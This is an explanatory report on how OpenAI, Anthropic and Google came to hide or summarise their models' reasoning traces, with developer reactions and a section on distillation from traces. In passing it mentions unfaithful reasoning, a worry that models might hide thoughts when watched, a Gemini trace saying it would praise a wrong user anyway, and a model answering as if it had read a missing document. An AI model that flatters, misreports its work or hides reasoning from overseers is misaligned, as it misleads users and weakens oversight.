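OpenAI wants chat users to see a summary whether they use ChatGPT or an app built on gpt-oss. Its two policies differ only for programmers, who get the raw trace from gpt-oss but not from OpenAI's hosted models.

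OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3. As with its earlier reasoning models since o1-preview, it did not directly supervise the reasoning, and it warned that the text might be harmful. It still gave programmers the full text and told them to filter it, so it did not treat the risk of harmful text as reason enough to withhold a trace from them. OpenAI could offer customers of its hosted models the same arrangement. Unfiltered content therefore explains the summaries in ChatGPT better than it explains the restrictions in the API.

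Wanting to support research on monitoring doesn't explain the difference either. Outside researchers would presumably learn more about the risks of OpenAI's strongest models if they could read the traces, yet Apollo Research had to test o1 without them.

Competition fits the pattern better. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini but mostly scored below o3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 80.1% and o3 scored 83.3%. Rivals therefore had less to gain from its traces than from those of OpenAI's best models. They could also download the whole model, so hiding its reasoning would have protected little.

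Safety could also account for part of the difference, because a more capable model's trace might contain dangerous details that gpt-oss could not supply. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at harmful biological and cyber tasks, to see what an attacker might achieve. According to OpenAI, even this version did not reach the "High" level of capability in its safety framework. OpenAI does not make this safety argument about traces in the gpt-oss documents, but comparing the two product lines does not rule it out.

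Alibaba, like OpenAI, has both open and closed models, and it returns raw reasoning from both. OpenAI gives programmers the raw trace only for its open-weight models. The two companies therefore differ on their closed models, where each was free to decide whether to show the trace.

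## Why did Anthropic show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and later stop?

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning trace, partly to help them check answers, but warned that it might decide differently for later models. It switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. From April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no readable reasoning by default, and in June 2026 Anthropic said that the API never returns the raw trace of Claude Fable 5.

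Anthropic's stated reasons also changed, and included length, security and speed. Length and speed explain why many customers might prefer a summary, or no reasoning at all. Only security could explain why Anthropic withholds the raw trace from customers who want it, and Anthropic said little about what it meant by security.

### The case for showing it

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the post that introduced the feature, lists three benefits of a visible trace. The main one for customers was trust, since people who can see how Claude reached an answer can understand and check it more easily. Anthropic also cited its research on alignment (making models behave as intended), in which researchers had looked for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers, a possible sign of deception. Finally, Anthropic found the traces interesting. Some of its researchers with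 backgrounds in mathematics and physics thought Claude approached hard problems much as they did, trying several angles and rechecking results.

The alignment benefit is a weak reason for publishing traces, because Anthropic's own researchers can read them even if they aren't published. It would be a stronger reason if outside researchers also used the traces for alignment research, but Anthropic did not make that argument in the post.

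Anthropic listed the drawbacks in the same post. It had not applied its "character training", which shapes the personality of Claude's answers, to the reasoning, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever it needed to. The reasoning could therefore sound detached and include wrong or half-formed ideas, which some users might find frustrating. OpenAI had said that o1's reasoning was similarly untrained and gave that as a reason to hide it, but Anthropic published Claude's with a warning.

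Anthropic also doubted that the traces were faithful. Its results suggested that models often base decisions on factors they never mention in their reasoning.

The remaining drawbacks concerned security. Attackers might study the trace to design better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Anthropic also raised what it called a much more speculative possibility, that a model might start to think less predictably or hide some of its thoughts if it learned during training that people would see them.

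Anthropic expected these security problems to be worse with more capable models. It therefore called the visible trace a "research preview" and promised to weigh the pros and cons again for future releases. In a footnote, it suggested training the model to answer truthfully when asked about its thoughts but not to reveal them by default. Anthropic did not mention that rivals might train their own models on the traces, although DeepSeek had invited people to do that with R1's.

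### Full text, with some passages encrypted

When a request used the reasoning mode, the API returned a thinking block with the full trace, followed by the answer. The block also had a signature, which at that time only proved that Claude had written the text. The signature did not need to hold a copy of the trace, since the customer already had one.

The one exception was when Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of the reasoning. The server then encrypted some or all of the reasoning and returned it as a "redacted_thinking" block. Anthropic gave child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons as examples of the topics involved. Claude app users would see a message that the rest of the thought process was not available. API customers could send the unreadable block back with their next request.

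Encrypting the passage let Claude consider harmful material while working out a harmless answer. Anthropic gave programmers a test prompt that always triggered a redacted block, so they could check how their software handled one. It also suggested wording they could use to tell their users that the encryption was automatic and did not affect the quality of the answer.

OpenAI did not discuss this kind of filter when it explained why it hid o1's reasoning. Anthropic intended to use its filter rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high. The filter could catch only what the safety systems recognised, and it did not stop attackers from learning from the rest of the trace. But it shows that a developer can filter harmful passages without hiding every trace.

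### Summaries in Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, a smaller model would now condense "lengthy thought processes". Anthropic said this was necessary only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full. Users who needed every raw trace for advanced prompt engineering (refining instructions to a model) could ask the sales team for a new "Developer Mode". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for both models, repeats the 5% figure.

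The 5% figure is a share of traces, and because Anthropic summarised the longest ones, it must have summarised a larger share of the reasoning text. For example, if the long traces averaged 20 times the length of the others, the 5 long traces in every 100 would contain as much text as 100 short ones. Only 95 short traces would remain, so customers would get a summary of slightly more than half of all the reasoning. Anthropic did not publish the lengths, so the true share is unknown. Long traces also probably come mostly from hard problems, where users have the most to check.

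Willison was frustrated to hear that Claude 4 withheld some of its reasoning, but he concluded from the 5% claim in the system card that this was quite rare.

Anthropic's guide to moving to Claude 4 gave programmers a different impression. On launch day, *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* (Willison, 2025) quoted a passage from the guide, which said that the API for Claude 4 models "returns a summary of Claude's full thinking process". The passage doesn't mention that most traces are short enough to appear in full, so a programmer who read only the guide would have expected a summary every time.

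Both might be roughly true. In its documentation as of October 2025, Anthropic notes that the first few lines of the displayed reasoning are "more verbose" than the rest. Perhaps the API passed on the start of each trace almost unchanged and condensed only what came after a certain point. A short trace would then end before the condensing began. Anthropic does not confirm this in the documentation, and warns that the way it summarises may change.

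Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning trace in October 2025. Anthropic had changed its policy only for new models, as its promise to reconsider the policy with each release had implied.

Starting with Claude 4, the signature field also contains the model's full reasoning in encrypted form, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

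### What "preventing misuse" could mean

In the launch post, Anthropic linked the summaries only to the length of the reasoning. Length is a good reason to show a summary first, but not to make customers contact the sales team for the full reasoning.

Anthropic also gave security as a reason. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company described the change as a way "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". In the passage that Willison quoted, it similarly wrote that summaries provide the full benefits of the reasoning "while preventing misuse". Anthropic has kept this phrase in its documentation ever since, without explaining there what kind of misuse it means.

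One possible reason is jailbreaking, a danger that Anthropic had described in February and that more capable models were expected to make worse. Anthropic did consider Opus 4 more dangerous than its predecessor, and released it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it released Sonnet 4 under Level 2, the same level as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and summarised its reasoning too. This is only weak evidence against the jailbreaking explanation, because Anthropic may have wanted one format for both models.

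The 5% claim is a bigger problem for this explanation. If Anthropic displayed 95% of traces in full, summarising the long ones would do little to stop attackers, who could still study how Claude reasoned about a forbidden request whenever the trace was short.

Anthropic may also have wanted to stop rivals from using the reasoning to train their own models. Long traces from hard problems are probably the most useful for that, which would better explain withholding only those. Sending customers to the sales team is also consistent with this motive because Anthropic would know who was getting the text, although this would also help it keep out jailbreakers. On the evidence of May 2025 alone, copying is the better explanation, but Anthropic's wording covers both.

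### A change that users had to discover

Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post, later tried to work out whether the 5% claim still held. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one commenter noted that Anthropic was very open about its summaries up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 don't discuss them. The commenter thought the omission might be deliberate, but would have been slightly surprised if Anthropic had changed its approach without saying so. The thread also includes the API documentation's sentence about returning a summary, which had been public since the launch of Claude 4.

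The missing passages do not prove that Anthropic changed how much it showed, but readers of the system cards could no longer find out. Anthropic's instructions for programmers had described summaries without the 5% figure since the launch of Claude 4. In the November 2026 version of its *Thinking* guide, which covers models as old as Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic writes that what customers see is "never the raw chain of thought". Either Anthropic began to summarise short traces as well, or one of its two descriptions is imprecise.

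The 5% figure cannot apply to one model, the limited-release Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says in documentation from June 2026 that this model "summarizes from the first token", so customers see even its shortest traces as summaries.

### Empty fields by default

Claude Opus 4.6 returned a summary of its reasoning by default, but with Opus 4.7, Anthropic stopped returning even the summary unless a customer requested it. On 16 April 2026, Willison added support for Opus 4.7 to his own software, along with a new option to display the summarised reasoning (Willison 2026, *llm-anthropic 0.25*).

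Customers who switched from one model to the other without changing this setting got empty thinking fields and no error message. The how-to site allthings.how called this a "silent change", although Anthropic described the new default in its documentation.

Anthropic offers the empty field so that the answer starts to arrive sooner, since the server sends only the signature and no reasoning text. This suits software that never displays the reasoning. A customer who wants the summary can restore it with one setting.

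Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also stopped showing the summaries by default. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, wrote on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code no longer needed them, that omitting them reduced the delay, and that users could turn them back on in their settings. One user asked to see the actual reasoning instead, which would avoid the delay of summarizing it. This user often found useful things in the reasoning, and would stop Claude and redirect it if it was thinking in the wrong direction.

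That request shows that the argument from speed explains little. A second model needs time to write a summary, whereas the raw text is available as soon as Claude writes it. DeepSeek and Alibaba send their models' raw reasoning to customers as it appears.

Doubts about whether the reasoning is faithful are unlikely to be Anthropic's main reason for excluding it, though another user in the thread suggested them as a possible reason. Anthropic had the same doubts in February 2025 and published the traces anyway, and summarizing an unfaithful trace does not make it more faithful.

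The change came at a bad time for Anthropic's relations with programmers. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse, including a widely shared post by a senior director at the chip company AMD saying Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic said it had adjusted the default level of reasoning in Claude Code but denied that a shortage of computing power was the cause. Users could not read the raw traces to check whether Claude was reasoning less carefully.

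### Fable 5 and the dispute over empty records

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available on 9 June 2026. In its guide to the two models, Anthropic states that the raw chain of thought is "never returned". Customers receive an empty field by default but can request a summary.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities. Fable 5 is widely available and has safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request. Mythos 5 has no such classifiers, and Anthropic offers it only to participants in Project Glasswing, its limited-release programme. Anthropic trusts these participants with a less restricted model but does not let them read its reasoning. If its main concern were that the public might misuse harmful text, it would have less reason to hide the reasoning from this group. A wish to protect the reasoning itself from any customer would explain the decision better, though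 Anthropic may also just not have wanted to maintain a separate format for a small group.

Later that month, the blogger Patrick McCanna looked through the session records that Claude Code saves on a user's computer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, he reports that he expected to find the model's reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no reasoning text. Anthropic holds the key to decrypt the signature. Claude Code can display some reasoning if the user presses a keyboard shortcut, but McCanna points out that this text is also a summary.

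He worried about audit trails. A company that uses Claude Code might promise a client or a regulator that it can reconstruct why the software took an action. It can record Claude's inputs, outputs and actions, but it cannot produce the reasoning from its own files. He also complained that the documentation was so indirect that a tired reader could miss the point.

The title of his post is overstated, since Anthropic had told programmers since May 2025 that the API returned a summary. But his complaint about clarity has some merit. Anthropic said in the Claude 4 launch post that customers would see most traces in full, and someone who finds an empty field in a record named "thinking" can't tell from the record alone why it is empty.

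A Hacker News thread about the post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0, had 200 points and 45 comments after four hours. One participant objected that users could not tell whether a model was repeating itself and wasting tokens, and wanted to know exactly what an agent was doing on their behalf. Another replied that OpenAI and Google also hide their models' reasoning, and guessed that they do so because it was expensive to develop and would show competitors how the models work. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 gives no reason for withholding the raw text.

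### Whether customers can still get full traces by contract

Anthropic advertised private access to full traces for at least a year, beginning with Developer Mode in May 2025. In its October 2025 documentation, it told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact sales. AWS's *Extended thinking*, in a version from January 2026, directed Amazon's customers to their account team. Anthropic's note was still in its documentation on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, and applied to Claude 4 models, which include Opus 4.7 and 4.8. McCanna likewise understood that full access required an enterprise agreement.

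The note then disappeared from the page. By September 2026, Anthropic had moved the general explanation to its *Thinking* guide, and *Extended thinking* covered only an older way of setting a budget for reasoning tokens. Anthropic may have ended the offer, or just lost the note when it rearranged the pages.

It is unclear from Anthropic's public documents whether such contracts still exist. The statement that Fable 5's raw trace is "never returned" suggests that nobody can buy access to it, but it describes the standard API and may not cover private agreements. An older contract could still be in force for Claude 4 models. Anthropic no longer advertises a way for ordinary customers to request access.

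### The rules in November 2026

The late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Thinking* guide describes three settings for displaying the reasoning, none of which returns the raw trace.

| Setting | Reasoning | Progress updates | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "summarized" | Summary | Short text that looks the same as a reasoning summary | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| "omitted" | Empty field | Empty field | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models |
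| "updates" (in testing) | Empty field | Short text | None |

Anthropic still uses redacted blocks for reasoning that it withholds on safety grounds, so it has kept the narrow filter from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added general summaries on top. If harmful passages were the only problem, the filter alone could have continued to handle them. Anthropic may have found that the filter missed too much, but it does not say so in the guide.

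Customers might try to bypass the display settings by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in its answer. On several recent models, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable series, the API may refuse this and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells programmers to read the thinking blocks instead, but these contain at most a summary of the reasoning.

Hiding the trace achieves little if the model will repeat it on request, and the refusals close that gap. OpenAI had the same problem in 2024, when it sent warnings to people who asked o1 about its reasoning. Anthropic's approach is milder, since a customer loses one answer and can send the request to another model. It also resembles part of the middle way from the February 2025 footnote, in which the model would keep its thoughts private by default and perhaps refuse some requests about them. Under that middle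 way, the model should also always be truthful when asked about its thinking, whereas a refusal gives the customer no account of it.

Progress updates are separate from the model's reasoning. When a recent Claude model uses tools on a long task, it can write a short note before each tool call to tell the person watching what it has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, Claude is fixing a login test that fails after an hour. It reports that it has confirmed the cause, an expired token that the program never refreshes, and is about to edit the file. The "updates" setting lets an app show these notes while keeping the reasoning hidden.

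On Opus 5, the notes Claude wrote between tool calls arrived as ordinary text. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that they now come in thinking blocks, which are empty by default. An app that displayed the notes will stop showing them, without an error, until its programmer changes the setting. Even then, the app receives only a summary of each note, usually a sentence or two long, and the model may skip the note. Claude also writes fewer notes in long chains of tool calls, where a person watching would probably need them most.

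## Why did Google withdraw Gemini's raw thoughts, and how did developers respond?

Google removed Gemini's "raw thoughts", its name for the reasoning trace, from the API in January 2025. In May 2025 it replaced them with summaries in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, the website where programmers try out Gemini models. Google explained why summaries suit the app, but not why it took the raw text away from programmers. Many programmers objected on Google's developer forum, and a Google product manager replied that the company could explore bringing the text back. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have restored it for any Gemini model.

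### The first removal

Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as a public preview on 19 December 2024, three months after o1-preview. Google advertised in its Gemini API changelog that the model "lets you see the model's thought process while it generates a response". The API returned the thoughts and the answer as two labelled parts. Google warned in its first guide to the model that the thoughts could be "quite verbose" and advised programmers to consider how much of them to show end users.

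By the January 2025 edition of Google's guide, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, the API returned thoughts only if a programmer set the include_thoughts field to "true". Then that setting stopped working. In the forum thread *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a programmer reported that the model version released on 21 January had returned thoughts one day and none the next. On 31 January, Deshpande (2025) wrote in the same thread that he had tried 100 queries without getting any thoughts back.

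A Google employee reproduced the problem and asked the internal team about it, so the change seems to have surprised some of Google's own staff. In *Any news about the missing “thinking” part in the API @Logan_Kilpatrick*, PriNova appealed to Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager for Gemini. The employee then reported that the team had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio. The model still reasoned as before. The employee expected the decision to be permanent and gave no reason for it.

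Fear of copying is a better explanation for this first removal than verbosity, because programmers who found the thoughts too long could leave the setting off. A program can collect thousands of traces through an API, whereas AI Studio is built for a person typing prompts. The timing is also suggestive, since DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January and invited people to train on its traces, but Google did not link the removal to that release.

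Flash Thinking reached the Gemini app in February, according to 9to5Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that always reasons before it answers, followed on 25 March. VentureBeat later described the model's visible reasoning as a key advantage over OpenAI's o1 and o3.

| Period | API | AI Studio | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2024 to late January 2025 | Raw thoughts | Raw thoughts | No reasoning model |
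| Late January to 20 May 2025 | No thoughts | Raw thoughts | Raw thoughts from February, by users' accounts |
| After 20 May 2025 | Summary on request | Summary | Summary |

### The switch to summaries

Google made the second change on 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, I/O. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, presented thought summaries as an addition to the API "for more transparency" but did not mention that AI Studio would lose the raw text. Three days later, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) stated that the raw chain of thought in AI Studio had been "updated with the new thought summaries".

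API customers, who had received no thoughts for almost four months, gained access to summaries. In *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, a Google employee told programmers that the include_thoughts setting worked again with a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Google's summariser turns the full thoughts into a shorter text with headings, key details and a record of any tools the model used. Kilpatrick described the summary as "purely cosmetic", because Google's system produces it after the reasoning and the model does not depend on it.

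Google Cloud's *Berpikir* ("Thinking"), the Indonesian edition of a guide for business customers, includes a sample thought summary, in English, for solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0. Headed "My Thought Process for Solving the Quadratic Equation", it describes factoring the equation, checking the result with the quadratic formula and by completing the square, and then substituting x = −2. The tone is chatty, with phrases such as "My gut tells me".

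In a sample response to a logic puzzle, Google lists 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens, so nearly two thirds of the output the customer pays for is text that Google does not return.

### What developers said they had lost

The main protest was a thread on Google's developer forum, *Massive Regression*, which the user Ji_LingXuan opened on the day of the switch. The opening post received 107 likes, and the thread received 105 replies, the last in September 2025. The thread had 9,443 views by July 2026, according to a list of related threads under PriNova's post.

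Many participants had used the raw thoughts to catch misunderstandings. One wrote in *Massive Regression* that the thoughts often showed that Gemini had subtly misread a question, or had failed to process a document but answered as if it had found it. Another participant often realized from reading the thoughts that their own prompt had left out crucial context.

Programmers also lost a way to tune prompts. In *Massive Regression*, one described the usual method as writing a prompt, observing what the model does, adding conditions and repeating until the output is predictable enough for a product. He argued that programmers need to watch a reasoning model's reasoning as they do this because the answer depends so heavily on it. Someone who built agents, systems in which a model carries out a series of steps, said the raw thoughts had "helped enormously" with tuning the agents.

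For some people the thoughts were more useful than the answer. One participant often asked Gemini to list 200 candidates, rate them and pick the best ten. They used to get something useful within seconds, probably because they could read the candidates as the model listed them, but after the raw thoughts were withdrawn they waited up to five minutes. Others valued the bluntness of the raw text. One recalled the kind of passage in which the model wrote that the user was clearly wrong but that it would praise them anyway. Another complaint was that customers could no longer use the text to check the token count they were billed for.

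A few people said they would switch to a competitor. One now found DeepSeek's R1 more valuable than Gemini. Another, whose applications already had customers, planned to return to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its reasoning was still visible. Anthropic announced its own move to summaries two days after Google's, but a participant pointed out that the new Claude models would still show most traces in full.

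Hardly anyone defended the change. One participant called it a good decision and blamed DeepSeek, and another replied that it was good for Google but not for developers. Several others accepted that Google might want to protect its technology but still wanted the raw text back. They proposed compromises, such as showing it only in AI Studio and the app, limiting daily API requests for it, or requiring customers to verify their identity.

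Many of the descriptions in the thread are specific, which makes it good evidence that people used the raw thoughts in these ways. It is not a reliable guide to how many developers did so, because people who were content with summaries had little reason to post under that title, and at least one participant created an account just to complain.

Some of the anger was also about a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released on 6 May, which many participants considered worse than the March version. When they wrote that Gemini's answers had got worse, they may have been blaming the summaries for faults in the new version. Kilpatrick acknowledged many reports that this version did worse on certain tasks and said Google was working on improvements.

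### Google's replies

In the first official reply, a Google employee confirmed the switch and asked people why they needed raw thoughts. This irritated participants because Google had asked only after removing the thoughts.

A product manager for the Gemini API later conceded in *Massive Regression* that developers needed "sufficient heads up" before changes, and promised early notice in future. The manager's only comment on the summaries was that product teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons, none of which the manager listed. The manager asked developers to help Google find the right amount of detail, but several replied that no summary would be detailed enough.

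Kilpatrick's full reply appears below a post by Yiu (2025) from 31 May, so it came at least eleven days after the switch. He distinguished between Google's products, and wrote in *Massive Regression* that Google was building the Gemini app as a universal assistant. He said the percentage of the app's users who read the thoughts was "very small", though he gave no figure, and that summaries therefore made the app a better product.

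Like OpenAI's appeal to user experience, this argument supports showing summaries first but not removing the raw text. One participant noted that popular chat interfaces already kept the raw text in a panel that was closed by default.

Kilpatrick largely agreed with the critics where developers were concerned. He said the value of raw thoughts was clear, accepted that some uses require them, and thought it reasonable to want them in the API too. He described returning them to AI Studio as "something we can explore". In the long term, he could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models would do more while reasoning, including using tools, and people would need to trace what had happened.

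He also explained that when Google removed the raw thoughts from the API, it left them in AI Studio because developers needed them there. By his own account that need remained, so something else must have outweighed it in May, but he did not say what.

### The reasons that others supplied

Commentators mostly suggested that Google withdrew the raw thoughts to prevent distillation. A participant in *Massive Regression* suggested that Google did not want competitors to train models on Gemini's reasoning, and thought that OpenAI used summaries for the same reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that a competitor could train models on raw traces.

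Concern about distillation, in which others train their models on Gemini's output, explains the order of events better than Google's stated reasons do. Google first removed the raw thoughts from the API, where copying is easiest, and kept them where people read them manually. The risk was real, since outsiders trained models on Gemini's traces and Google later reported attempts to extract its reasoning.

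But preventing copying explains the second removal, in May, less well. One compromise developers proposed, showing raw thoughts in AI Studio but not in the API, was the arrangement Google had just ended. If Google ended it to prevent copying, it must have thought the arrangement still exposed too much. That is possible, since a rival can automate a website too. Google may also have wanted the same format in all its products once it had built a summariser for the API. Google's 2025 statements suggest that preventing copying was the most likely reason for the January removal and a plausible reason for the May one.

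Kambhampati also offered what he called a cynical explanation of OpenAI's original decision, that the company had realised people would notice how incoherent the raw text was. He said R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. This is unlikely to explain Google's decision, because Google had already shown Gemini's thoughts for five months and users liked them. One participant rated them above both OpenAI's summaries and DeepSeek's "stream-of-consciousness".

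His more serious objection was to the developers' belief that the text shows how a model reaches its answer. Experiments have found that models trained on false traces with correct results can learn to solve problems as well as models trained on good traces, which suggests that the content of a trace may matter less than it appears to. This is a reason for caution, but the raw thoughts can still help with debugging. A programmer who reads that Gemini has misunderstood an instruction can rewrite it and see whether the answer improves.

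### Encrypted signatures and the 2026 interface

Developers were still waiting for readable thoughts when Kilpatrick announced in his reply that the API now supported thought signatures, Google's form of encrypted reasoning. These helped the model continue after a tool call but did not help people debug prompts.

Google then built a new interface around them, the Interactions API, which it launched in December 2025. In May 2026 it reorganised the API's responses into a list of steps, in which the model's thoughts appear in order alongside its tool calls and answers. A thought step includes a signature even when the model has barely reasoned. The optional summary may be missing because the programmer did not ask for it, the request was too simple, or the thought is an image.

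Customers who manage the conversation themselves must return these steps unchanged. For some models, Google enforces this even at the lowest reasoning level. Google Cloud warns that the request fails with an error if the signatures are missing.

Google has a mixed record on its promise of early notice. According to its changelog, it announced the move to steps on 6 May 2026, 20 days before the new format became the default. But in December 2025 it renamed the field that counts thought tokens, which could break customers' software, and the changelog entry is dated the day of the change.

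### Whether raw thoughts came back

Google stated in its September 2026 guide that the API outputs only the summary, even though the model generates full thoughts. The November edition of *Berpikir*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen, also describes summaries as the only readable form of the thoughts.

In August 2026, Google Cloud's guide to Agent Studio, its testing website for business customers, described the contents of the Thoughts panel as summaries that are on by default. Earlier in the guide, it told users they could view the "full thinking process", but this is probably loose wording, because the description of the panel is more specific and matches the rest of Google's documentation.

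Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists no return of raw thoughts between late October and 3 December 2026, a period that includes most of the Gemini 4 releases. This is weaker evidence than the guides, because Google's changelog never recorded the two removals. A brief or limited return could have gone unrecorded, but there is no sign of one.

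Like OpenAI, Google discloses full reasoning only for its open-weight models. These include the Gemma 4 family, which Google released in April 2026 with a reasoning mode.

Kilpatrick had imagined raw thoughts becoming essential for AI agents, and that need has since grown. In May 2026 Google began to offer agents that can plan, run code, manage files and browse the web on its servers, but it did not restore the raw thoughts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the protest, is no longer available. Since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected API requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

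## How much does the risk of distillation explain?

Outsiders most often suggest that developers hide reasoning traces to prevent distillation. In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" as only one of several factors in its decision to hide o1's reasoning, but by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic said openly that they were protecting traces from copying. This motive explains the API restrictions they added in 2026 very well, but it explains less well why Google and Anthropic let people read the full reasoning of some of their best models in early 2025.

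### What a student model learns from a trace

Researchers call the model that writes the training text the teacher and the model that learns from that text the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable under the student. The loss measures how far the student's predictions still are from that text.

Suppose that the question is q and the answer consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. A copier who has only the answer minimises

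L(answer) = − Σ log p(aⱼ | q, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives each token after reading everything before it. A copier who also has the trace, r₁ to rₘ, minimises

L(trace and answer) = − Σ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) − Σ log p(aⱼ | q, r₁ … rₘ, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

If the answer is again the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, written as the single token 21, the loss on the answer alone has one term. If the student gives 21 a probability of 5%, its loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training lowers the loss by making 21 more likely straight after the question. It doesn't show the student how to work out the answer, so the student may just memorise 21, which won't help with any other pair of numbers.

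When the training data includes the trace, the loss has a term for every token of the working. Training makes the student more likely to start by dividing the larger number by the smaller, write 147 as the remainder, and then divide 462 by 147. The student can use the same steps on other numbers. If the trace contains a mistake and its correction, the student also gets an example of how to catch one. The answer is also easier to learn because the student now predicts it after the working. Once it has written "147 = 7 × 21 + 0", it might give 21 a probability of 95%, for a loss of about 0.05.

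Real answers are rarely this bare. In Anthropic's sample, Claude's answer to the divisor question names Euclid's algorithm and describes the repeated division, so a copier could learn some of the method from the answer. Answers mostly leave out the failed attempts, the checks and the decisions to try something else. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, gives this as the reason traces are especially valuable training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, also calls traces a prime target.

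A copier could train a student model with reinforcement learning instead of traces, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct attempts that the student already makes, and on hard problems a weak student may make almost none unless it first trains on traces.

### Two early results

DeepSeek tested distillation using its own model, R1. According to the R1 preprint, it trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which contained reasoning, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 79.8% for R1.

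DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's traces, and it scored 47.0%. Copying a strong model's reasoning therefore worked much better than having the smaller model develop its own reasoning through reinforcement learning, and it used far less computing power. Further tuning might have improved the reinforcement learning result, but the gap is large.

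*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a copier may need only 1,000 reasoning traces. The researchers collected 59,000 questions, with traces and answers generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave hardly better results.

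The test has only 30 questions, so the rise to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. The student model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples probably taught it to use that knowledge in longer and more careful reasoning, rather than teaching it new mathematics. Only slightly more than half of the traces ended in a correct answer, which also suggests that the student was learning how to reason.

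Long traces seem to help later training as well. The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* describes experiments on two small models by researchers at IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. Models trained on long chains of reasoning did better than those trained on short ones, and gained more from reinforcement learning afterwards.

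### Full traces compared with summaries

OpenAI and Google return summaries, so the more relevant comparison for their policies is between a trace and a summary. OpenAI made this comparison in an internal study of coding and defensive cybersecurity. It started each training run from the same student model. One version learned from the answers, reasoning summaries and exchanges with tools that customers normally see. The other also learned from the teacher's exact traces.

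According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries after the first stage of training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and the computing power as the amount available when the student answers.

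One possible explanation is that student models learn a longer style of reasoning from full traces, which helps only when they have room to use it. A summary seems to reduce what a copier can learn without preventing copying. OpenAI has an interest in showing that traces need protection, so the finding that went against that interest is probably the more reliable part of the study.

### What the companies allege

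Outsiders have sometimes recovered reasoning that a developer meant to hide, so the companies' complaints cover hidden traces as well as ordinary answers.

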